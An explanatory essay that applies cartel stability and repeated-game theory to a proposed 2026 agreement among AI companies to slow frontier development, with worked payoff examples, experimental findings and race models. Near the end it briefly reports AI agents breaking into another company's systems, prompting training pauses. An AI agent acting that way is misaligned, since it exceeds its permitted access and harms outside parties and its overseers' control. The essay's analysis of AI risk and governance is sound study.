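# Cartel stability theory and agreements among AI firms to slow down

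## What a cartel is and what AI firms would be agreeing to

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to restrict competition among themselves, for example on price, output or product development. Most cartels exist to raise profits, which their members do by charging more or producing less than they would if each acted alone. Economists have studied when such agreements hold and why they break since the 1960s. In 2026 several leading AI companies began to discuss a similar arrangement for the sake of safety. Under this restraint agreement, they would develop or release models more slowly than they otherwise would. Each member would have to hold back and trust its rivals to do the same, and each could gain by breaking the agreement. Research on cartels can therefore help assess whether a restraint agreement could last and which features of the AI industry would strengthen or weaken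 it. The comparison is only partial, because slowing down for safety differs from fixing prices in what the firms want, who bears the harm and how the law treats it.

### Few sellers and a reason to cheat

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider what the others will do, as aircraft makers must. The market for the most capable AI models also tends toward oligopoly. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) attribute this mainly to costs. Training a model is very expensive and serving it to one more customer is cheap, so the biggest producers have the lowest average costs, while scarce talent, data and computing power keep newcomers out. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier (the highest capability reached so far) and intense competition behind it. Frontier developers are the firms able to build models at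 or near that level.

Oligopolists can collude explicitly, by communicating and reaching an agreement. They can also collude tacitly, without doing either, when each firm keeps its price up because it expects the others to answer a cut with cuts of their own. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, note that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. Economists use the word because the outcome can look the same as that of explicit collusion. AI firms could likewise slow down under a signed agreement, or each could slow down for as long as it saw the others doing so.

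Either way, they would face the same problem. Suppose six firms sell an identical product and share a monopoly profit of 60 million a month, 10 million each. If one firm cuts its price slightly below the agreed level, it takes nearly the whole market, and nearly the whole 60 million, until the others notice. Then they cut their prices too, and the extra profit disappears for everyone. The group earns the most when all six keep to the agreed price, but any one firm can earn more for a while by being the only one to break it. Economists call the breach a defection and the response to it punishment or retaliation. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, punishment must cost the defector more than it gained by defecting, and the other firms must still find it worth carrying out when the time comes, since a price war hurts them too.

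The University of Chicago economist George Stigler put this problem at the centre of the theory in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He assumed that oligopolists want to collude, because their combined profit is highest when they act as a single monopolist, however many of them there are. He argued that they so often fail because their agreements are hard to police. A member that can secretly violate the agreement earns more than one that conforms, so "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". Enforcement is mostly a matter of detecting violations, because once rivals know of a price cut they match it and the violator loses its advantage.

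Cheating is hard to detect because a firm seldom sees its rivals' prices. It can see that it has lost customers, but that also happens by chance. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the firm to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. Losing 20 rounds of 50, when chance would give 15, is weak evidence of cheating, but losing 400 of 1,000, when chance would give 300, is strong evidence. Stigler thought the best remedy was to fix each firm's market share and inspect its output, a method that legal cartels used widely. Firms that have to hide their agreement can rarely use this method because it leaves evidence in their records.

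### The conditions that help collusion hold

Later economists turned Stigler's question into a list of market features that make collusion easier or harder. The report by Ivaldi and colleagues is the standard version. For each feature they work out how much weight firms must give to future profits before keeping to the agreement pays. These are the main conditions on the list:

- Collusion is easier among few firms, because each gets a larger share of the joint profit and has less to win by taking the others' customers.
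- It is easier among similar firms, because a firm with lower costs, more capacity or a better product gains more from defecting and has less to fear from punishment.
- It is easier when firms can see each other's conduct, because they can then tell a defection from bad luck.
- It is easier when firms interact often, because punishment then comes soon after the offence.
- It is easier behind barriers to entry, because newcomers would otherwise compete away the profits that the members are trying to protect.

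Ivaldi and colleagues see little scope for collusion where entry is open, firms interact rarely, or innovation drives the market, whatever the other conditions. Innovation makes collusion harder because a firm that expects a breakthrough to upend the market, whether its own or a rival's, puts less value on the future profits it would lose by cheating. Frontier AI is among the most innovation-driven markets.

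The report judges collusion over research and development "very unlikely" because such an agreement would be hard to monitor, research projects have uncertain outcomes, and long lags separate a decision from its results. A restraint agreement among AI firms would be an agreement about research and development, so this judgment counts against its prospects. But the evidence is thin, since the report gives the subject a single paragraph, with no model or case, and considers only firms that collude for profit without communicating.

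That last limitation applies to the whole list. Davies and Olczak, in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, observe that the repeated-game model behind the conventional wisdom fits tacit collusion better than overt collusion, though economists sometimes write as if it fitted both equally well. Firms that can talk can settle what the terms mean, exchange records and hear a rival's explanation before retaliating. An open agreement might therefore survive in a market where a silent understanding would not. Meeting all five conditions would not by itself produce an agreement, however. The conditions bear on whether firms *could* sustain collusion, and Ivaldi and colleagues stress that the same market can settle into full competition or full collusion.

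### Safety as a problem between companies

The case for treating AI safety as a collective action problem between companies goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI. AI companies have the ordinary reasons to make safe products (customers, liability, regulation), but Askell and colleagues judged these weaker than in older industries, partly because buyers cannot assess the risk and much of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers. Competition weakens them further if being first is valuable. When one company cuts its safety testing to get ahead, its rivals cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up in roughly the same relative positions with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues took this "race to the bottom" from a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues and asked what would let companies escape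 it.

Their tool is a game in which two companies each choose to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, or to defect. Write *a* for what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect, and let *p* be the probability it puts on the other cooperating. Cooperating is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

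Five things make this more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), a bigger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate, a smaller gain from being the only one to defect, and a worse outcome if everybody defects. An example with invented numbers shows how changing one of these can change the company's best choice. With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, defecting is better at any level of trust. If *a*, the payoff from mutual cooperation, rises to 5, cooperating is better whenever the company thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

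Askell and colleagues admit that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may defect without meaning to, and that a vague agreement makes it unclear what counts as breaking it. Their proposal was also milder than a restraint agreement. They wanted a minimum standard for safety work, and pointed out that companies could share one and still compete in research. A restraint agreement limits the research itself, or what the company does with the results. The most similar cartel agreements are those to produce less or to build fewer factories. Ivaldi and colleagues find that broadly the same conditions apply to these as to price agreements, with more caveats for factories, because such investments come in bursts and are hard to reverse. Large training runs share both traits to some extent.

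### What the firms could hold back

A restraint agreement can aim at pacing, which slows the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development, or at a pause, which stops development for a time. Anthropic's chief executive supports pacing and rejects a pause (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). An agreement must also specify which activities it restricts, and these could be at any stage of a model's development or use. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to carry out tasks such as writing code. The company then uses the model internally, increasingly for research towards the next model, and sells access to the public.

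| What the agreement limits | What a member gives up | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of operations spent on a model | The largest training runs | Get more out of each operation with better algorithms |
| The start of a training run | Time before its next model exists | Improve its methods, data and current models while it waits |
| Automated AI research | The help of its newest models in building their successors | Do research with people and older models, and sell the newest one |
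| Internal use | All work by the new model inside the company | Train another model with older tools |
| Public release | Customers and revenue for the new model | Use the model in-house, including for research |

Suppose two AI companies promise each other not to start a pretraining run for six months. One moves its engineers to safety work and lets its research slow. The other takes the chips it would have used for pretraining and does more reinforcement learning on its existing model, and it has that model run experiments on better training methods. Both have kept the promise, but when the six months end and both start their runs on the same day, the second company's run produces a much stronger model.

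*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of the size of such gaps from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks while its research continued. The group's median estimate is that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If a company instead waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period in which AI takes over that research, the median estimate is that full automation of the work would come about two weeks later. Both medians come from wide distributions, and the group favours a far stronger slowdown than Anthropic does. Still, there is a simple reason for the second measure to have more effect, which is that it slows the research itself, whereas Anthropic's research continued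 during the postponement.

Limits on training also have gaps. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed them. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A company that stopped pretraining at an agreed loss could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning.

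Release and research use can move in opposite directions. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) considers a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research. The public would then probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it. Under an agreement that covered only release, the researchers would get it first, and outsiders would see few new releases while research inside the company sped up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives separate figures for how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

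Price cartels have long had to deal with this kind of evasion. Stigler remarked that firms often cut prices secretly by changing something other than the price, and Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a tacit understanding not to cut prices also forbids a better product or a Christmas promotion. AI firms could respond by limiting several variables at once or by limiting risk itself. The AI Futures Project sketches the second approach for regulators. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the company would have to stay under a ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then no longer get around the limit by moving effort from one activity to another. But the assessors would have to agree on a number that nobody yet knows how to measure well, whereas an auditor can count operations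 or check when a training run began.

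## When keeping an agreement pays better than breaking it

Suppose several AI companies have agreed on what to limit and have found a way to measure it. Each company must still decide every month whether to stay within the limit. If they faced that decision only once, the agreement would be unlikely to hold. Repeating the decision can improve its chances, because the other companies can respond to a breach the next month.

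The economist James Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, worked out when the prospect of a return to competition can hold an agreement together. A supergame is an ordinary game that the same players repeat without end. Friedman proposed treating oligopoly as one, because firms that compete this year know they will compete again next year. He argued that the usual idea of a threat makes no sense in such a game, and wrote of "temptation" instead. After a defection, the firms go back to competing, and none needs persuading to do so because competing is its best choice once the others compete. Each firm only has to compare what it could gain by cheating today with what it would lose from then on.

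### The critical discount factor

Let *C* be a company's payoff per period when every company complies, *D* its payoff in a period when it alone defects, and *P* its payoff per period once the agreement has collapsed. *D* is the largest of the three and *P* the smallest. The discount factor δ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the company gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 counts as 90 if it comes one period from now and as 81 if it comes in two.

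A company that always complies gets

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − δ).

A company that defects now gets *D* once and *P* in every later period:

*D* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Compliance therefore pays at least as well as defection if

*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*P*, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*).

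Economists call the inequality the incentive constraint and its right-hand side the critical discount factor. The top of the fraction is the extra profit from one period of cheating. The bottom is the difference between the company's profit in that period and its profit per period after the agreement collapses. It is enough to check whether the company would defect now, because it will face the same choice next year.

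The derivation assumes that the other companies notice a defection after one period and never return to the agreement, a response game theorists call a grim trigger. If detection is slower or less certain, the company needs a higher discount factor to prefer keeping the agreement.

If two firms sell the same product and split a monopoly profit of 100 per period, each gets 50 as long as both keep the price up. A firm that slightly undercuts the other gets nearly all of the 100 for one period, and after that competition drives both profits to zero. The critical discount factor is therefore (100 − 50)/(100 − 0) = 0.5.

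In another example with invented numbers, two AI companies have a restraint agreement. Each gets 10 per period while both hold back and 16 if it alone pushes ahead. Once both are racing, each gets 6, since they still have models to sell. The critical discount factor is (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6. The agreement can hold at δ = 0.8, where complying is worth 50 in total and defecting 40, but not at δ = 0.5, where complying is worth 20 and defecting 22.

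| Example | *C* | *D* | *P* | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two price-setters | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restraint agreement | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.6 |
| The same, with a race that costs the companies little | 10 | 16 | 9 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a ruinous race | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0.375 |

Only *P* changes in the last two rows. It covers everything a company expects from an unrestrained race, including thinner margins and its own share of any disaster. When *P* falls from 6 to 0, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.375, so the agreement is easier to keep when companies expect a worse outcome without it. But *P* includes only harm that the company expects to suffer itself, so a danger that its managers do not believe in, or that would fall on other people, gives it no reason to keep the agreement.

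A very low *P* also creates a problem. Suppose one company defects when *P* is 0. Racing would then give both companies nothing, while restarting the agreement would give both 10, so they have a strong incentive to restart it. If the defector can foresee this, it can take its 16 now and return to 10 afterwards, and the punishment no longer deters it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games the prospect of restarting cooperation strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain. This problem is especially serious for AI companies, because they would punish a rival's racing by joining a race that they consider dangerous. A penalty that benefits the other side would be more credible. For example, the defector might have to pause development while its rivals caught up.

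Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies the formula to AI and derives conditions under which developers of artificial general intelligence would cooperate. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, although the audits in Young's model catch a defector only 80 percent of the time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a more general condition that allows for missed defections, but does not measure the chance of detection or the discount factor for AI governance. For now, researchers can use the formula to identify which changes would help an agreement, but not to determine whether a particular agreement would hold.

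### Why companies may race even when an agreement could hold

The incentive constraint shows that a company does best to comply *if it expects the others to comply*. If it expects them to race whatever it does, it should race too, however patient it is. Universal compliance backed by a grim trigger and universal racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no company gains by changing its own plan alone. There are usually many more, such as agreements to hold back only half as much. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone, but the theory does not predict which of these outcomes will occur.

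*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches the same result for a pause between two countries. Even when monitoring is good enough for both countries to prefer the pause to a race, racing remains an equilibrium, and the expectation of a race can keep them from reaching an agreement.

What a company expects matters more when it is costly to be the only one that complies. That cost appears nowhere in the critical discount factor. Suppose that in the restraint example a company gets 0 in a period when it holds back and its rival races. It is choosing between two plans, to comply until the rival defects or to race from the start. At δ = 0.8 the plans are worth this much in total:

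| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Comply until the rival defects | 50 | 24 |
| Race from the start | 40 | 30 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will comply, complying is better when 50*q* + 24(1 − *q*) > 40*q* + 30(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 37.5 percent. At δ = 0.65, just over the threshold of 0.6, *q* would have to be above about 81 percent. If the rival is as likely to race as to comply, complying is better only when δ is above 0.75. An agreement that barely satisfies the incentive constraint will therefore appeal only to companies that already trust each other.

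Talking can help companies settle on one of the many possible outcomes. But a promise to comply is weak evidence by itself. A company that secretly plans to race has just as much reason to make the promise, because it gets 16 in the first period instead of 6 if its rival holds back.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested these ideas with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect and the payoffs are ranked in the same order as in the restraint example. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. In the repeated games, each round was followed by another with a fixed probability that the participants knew. A 75 percent chance of another round served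 as a discount factor of 0.75. Participants could see what their partners had done, and when a game ended they started another, usually with a new partner. Nearly all of them played at least seven games.

The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of a game. The middle columns compare treatments below and above the critical discount factor. The last two columns use a stricter test, which is whether cooperating earns more than defecting against a partner who is equally likely to play a grim trigger or to defect throughout.

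| Game | Below the critical discount factor | At or above it | Fails the 50–50 test | Passes the 50–50 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Most people learned to stop cooperating when theory predicted that cooperation could not last, but only about half cooperated when it could, even after a good deal of practice. The stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better but still leaves a lot unexplained. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when the payoffs favour it so strongly that it is worthwhile even for people who are unsure of their partners.

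Cooperation varied widely between two treatments from the seventh game. In one, 86 percent of participants cooperated. The chance of another round was 87.5 percent, and both the gain from defecting alone and the loss from cooperating alone were small. In the other, hardly anybody cooperated, even though the chance of another round was 75 percent, well above the threshold of 50 percent. A lone cooperator in that treatment lost eight times as much as the two players could gain by cooperating. The treatment was a single session of 20 people, so the exact rate means little, but the direction of the result agrees with the rest of the data.

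Participants responded more to the chance of another round once they had practice. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, under one set of payoffs, raising that chance from about 10 to about 90 percent would increase cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a first game and from 20 to 81 percent in a fifteenth. AI companies will not get fifteen attempts at a restraint agreement. They may need less practice than the participants did, because they employ people who can work through the incentives in advance, but the experiments cannot show how much less.

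*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely resembles an AI race. Pairs of participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often they chose the unsafe option, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference.

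Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, people were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had made one in the round before. The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker. In the full models, the direct effect of race position was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for each person's first move. Both findings came from analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. Still, they fit the idea that people respond to what they expect of a rival at least as much as to the size of the danger.

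### Models of an AI race

The formula for the critical discount factor assumes that every period is alike, but in a race, research done this year changes who is ahead next year and what each company could gain by defecting. Two groups of researchers have built models that account for this.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states, one of them ahead in AI research. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could yield transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting benefit for the winner and lasting harm for the loser. Neither state knows how far away transformative AI is.

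Stafford and Trager study a trade between two states. The state that is behind stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the other state resumes research, both abandon the deal for good. Whether the deal can last depends largely on the size of the gap. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes even without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

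If ordinary advances are worth more, the deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. In their numerical example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the state behind would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to keep sharing. When they make losing the race less damaging, the deal fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. *P* has the same effect in the simple formula.

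Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays its rival in money. Sometimes only money works, but such a deal often unravels because the gap widens while the rival pauses research, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival anticipates this and resumes research while it still has a chance. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the rival close enough to race again. For some parameter values, the technology deal survives even if the leader cannot see whether its rival is doing research. However, only the state behind holds back in this model while the leader keeps working towards transformative AI, so it is not a model of pacing.

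A model in which both sides slow down appears in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of full speed, whatever the firms do. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average risk of disaster that racing brings:

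- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit from racing outweighs the risk even when both firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both firms pacing permanently.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

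In one of the model's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. By the model's formulas, two firms that start level with safety each get 0.40 if both pace forever and 0.34 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But if its rival never slows down, a leader that does gets about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing, so it races too.

For the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. The condition does not depend on *D*, the payoff of a lone defector, because the model assumes that each firm sees the other speed up and responds immediately. That is optimistic, as is the assumption that both firms know the risk. Firms that disagree about the danger could also disagree about which of the three cases they are in.

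*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, examines trust. It opens with a January 2026 exchange in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both spoke in favour of a pause if every competitor paused too. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never start again, so it cannot punish a rival by resuming the race. Each firm also learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and thinks the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. An endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely only when trust is high.

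## How slowing down for safety differs from fixing prices

A price cartel and a restraint agreement can have the same values of *C*, *D* and *P*, and therefore the same critical discount factor. But a cartel's members gain from higher prices, while the members of a restraint agreement gain from a lower risk of disaster. The source of the gain determines who the agreement hurts and who is harmed when a member breaks it. It also affects the temptation to cheat, because an AI firm that races ahead may endanger itself.

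### Who gains and who pays

| | Price cartel | Restraint agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the members' gain | Higher prices | A lower risk of disaster |
| Who bears the cost | Customers, who pay more or go without | Users, who wait longer for better models, and members that give up sales |
| Effect on others | Firms outside the cartel can also charge more | Anyone a disaster would hurt is safer, suppliers lose orders, and firms outside can catch up |
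| Effect of defection on the defector | A gain until the others retaliate | A gain in the race, but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt it too |

Cheating on a price cartel helps customers, so the public is better off if the cartel collapses. If fast AI development is dangerous, the public is better off if an agreement to slow down lasts, because cheating harms people who had no part in the agreement.

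The firms may still slow down too much if they ignore what their users lose by waiting, or too little if they ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Suppose a slowdown cuts the risk of disaster from 20 percent to 2 percent, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to people outside the firms. The slowdown spares those people 180 units of expected harm, so they benefit unless they lose more than that by waiting.

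In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that proposed the slowdown, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a year's delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. He argues that the delay is worth accepting because an extra year or two, if companies spent it on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

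Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. They argue that the agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The subscribers could be right that the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable even if the danger is real.

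Suppliers also stand to lose. Li Jia (李佳) reported in *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶？* (2026) that shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell by more than 6 percent and shares in Samsung fell by 4 percent on the first trading day after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI spoke in favour of slowing down.

### A race in which both firms can lose

An example with invented numbers shows how a shared danger changes the incentive to cheat. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and cause each firm a further loss of *L*. The risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if both firms hold back and 20 percent if both race. If no catastrophe occurs, the firms have equal chances of winning if both make the same choice, but a firm that races alone has an 80 percent chance.

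Suppose first that a lone racer creates a risk of 18 percent. Each firm's expected payoff is then:

| | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02*L* | 49 − 0.02*L* |
| It races alone | 0.82 × 80 − 0.18*L* | 65.6 − 0.18*L* |
| It holds back alone | 0.82 × 20 − 0.18*L* | 16.4 − 0.18*L* |
| Both race | 0.80 × 50 − 0.20*L* | 40 − 0.20*L* |

If the rival holds back, racing has the higher payoff when 65.6 − 0.18*L* > 49 − 0.02*L*, which means *L* < 103.75. If the rival races, racing has the higher payoff when 40 − 0.20*L* > 16.4 − 0.18*L*, which means *L* < 1,180.

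Below about 104, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. Between 104 and 1,180, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Above 1,180, each firm would hold back even if its rival raced.

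If a lone racer creates a risk of only 10 percent, it gets 0.90 × 80 − 0.10*L*, or 72 − 0.10*L*, and the firm that holds back gets 18 − 0.10*L*. Against a rival that holds back, racing pays better when *L* is below 23/0.08 = 287.5. Against a rival that races, it pays better when *L* is below 22/0.10 = 220. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is below 220. Between 220 and 287.5 it is chicken, in which each firm wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Above 287.5, both firms hold back.

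The two versions differ in how much risk each racer adds. In the first, the first firm to race adds 16 percentage points and the second adds only 2, so a firm whose rival is already racing gains almost no safety by holding back. In the second version, the first racer adds 8 points and the second adds 10, so holding back when a rival races still halves the risk. With these numbers, the game switches from stag hunt to chicken when the risk from a lone racer falls below 11 percent, halfway between 2 and 20.

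A race between AI companies could be a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. If one company's runaway system could cause a disaster by itself, most of the risk comes from the first company to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma version. If the main danger is that competition leads both companies to cut their testing, much of the risk comes from the second, which fits chicken better. The difference matters for an agreement because in chicken each company wants to race while the other holds back, and may try to commit to racing before the other does.

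The form of the game also depends on how much of the loss the firms count as their own. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 to the world, and a lone racer creates a risk of 18 percent. A firm that counts 1 percent of the loss has an *L* of 100 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 5 percent, *L* is 500 and the game is a stag hunt. At 20 percent, *L* is 2,000 and the firm holds back regardless of what its rival does. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a company run strictly for their financial benefit could have a low *L* even if its managers think the danger is enormous.

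In a stag hunt, *D* is smaller than *C*, so a firm loses by cheating even once. The agreement needs no threat of punishment, but each firm must trust the other to hold back. At *L* = 110, just inside the range, holding back together is worth only 1 more than racing alone, while holding back against a racer is worth 21.4 less than racing too. A firm would have to be about 96 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At *L* = 500, it would have to be only about 18 percent sure.

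### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people in the industry describe the decision to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* cites the signatories' view that no company can realistically slow down alone.

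In August 2026, a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas on the forum LessWrong challenged this description in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The argument applies to companies as well as countries. Two sides each decide whether to build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get zero. If one builds it, there is a probability *p* that it loses control of the AI and both sides suffer doom. Otherwise the builder wins and the other side loses as much as the builder gains. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the probability of doom is still *p*.

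Set the value of winning at 1 and let doom be *k* times as bad as winning is good. A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − *p*) − *kp*. This is worse than the zero it would get by pausing too if

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

Mutual restraint becomes stable only when the probability of doom exceeds 50 percent, if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, because pausing while the other side builds is still the worst choice. Ikaxas notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and concludes that an agreement is feasible in game-theoretic terms. The hard part would be assuring each side that the other was complying.

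The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions that fit a pacing agreement poorly. One is that a lone builder creates as much danger as two. The first company to race then adds all the risk, which rules out a game of chicken. Another is that holding back carries no risk. Companies that pace themselves still build more capable AI, so each has to weigh its gain from cheating against the *extra* risk its speed creates. If holding back together lowered the risk in the earlier example only to 15 percent instead of 2, with a lone racer still creating 18, the upper limit of the prisoner's dilemma would rise from *L* = 104 to *L* = 770. A weak agreement is therefore more tempting to break than a strong one, even when the companies fear disaster equally.

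The argument also uses the same *p* for both sides. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and control their systems, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A company that agrees may think its own AI would be much safer than its rival's. Suppose each of two companies puts the chance of doom at 5 percent if it wins the race and 30 percent if the other does. Suppose also that, for each company, winning without doom is worth 1, losing without doom −1, doom −9, and both pausing 0. Racing against a company that pauses is then worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than pausing too. If the rival races, pausing is worth −0.7 − 2.7 = −3.4, while racing is worth the average of 0.5 and −3.4, or −1.45. Because each company thinks its own AI would be safer, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does even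 though both would be better off if neither raced.

Readers of the post raised doubts about *k*. One pointed out that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which makes winning much more valuable. Ikaxas also considered a case that favours restraint, in which even the losing side's AI could get out of control and cause doom. If that risk were high enough, each side would pause whatever the other did.

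Researchers who model countries disagree in much the same way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring more growth. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race is also dangerous enough to make cooperation the better choice for both sides, so the problem is trust. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. These disagreements are about the payoffs, so better game theory will not settle them.

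In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no firm holds back alone. But OpenAI paused training after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, according to Axios, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a partial pause at Anthropic. These pauses are weak evidence about whether either company would accept a long delay while a rival kept going, because a company may stop briefly just to repair its own security.

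### How a slowdown could pay without any danger

Companies could also agree to slow down because racing is expensive. Suppose the prize is still 100, there is no risk of catastrophe, and a firm saves 5 in research spending by holding back. Two firms that race expect 50 each, and two that hold back expect 55 each. If only one races, it expects 80 and its rival expects 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms want an agreement, but only to save money on research. So a company's willingness to sign is weak evidence that it believes racing is dangerous.

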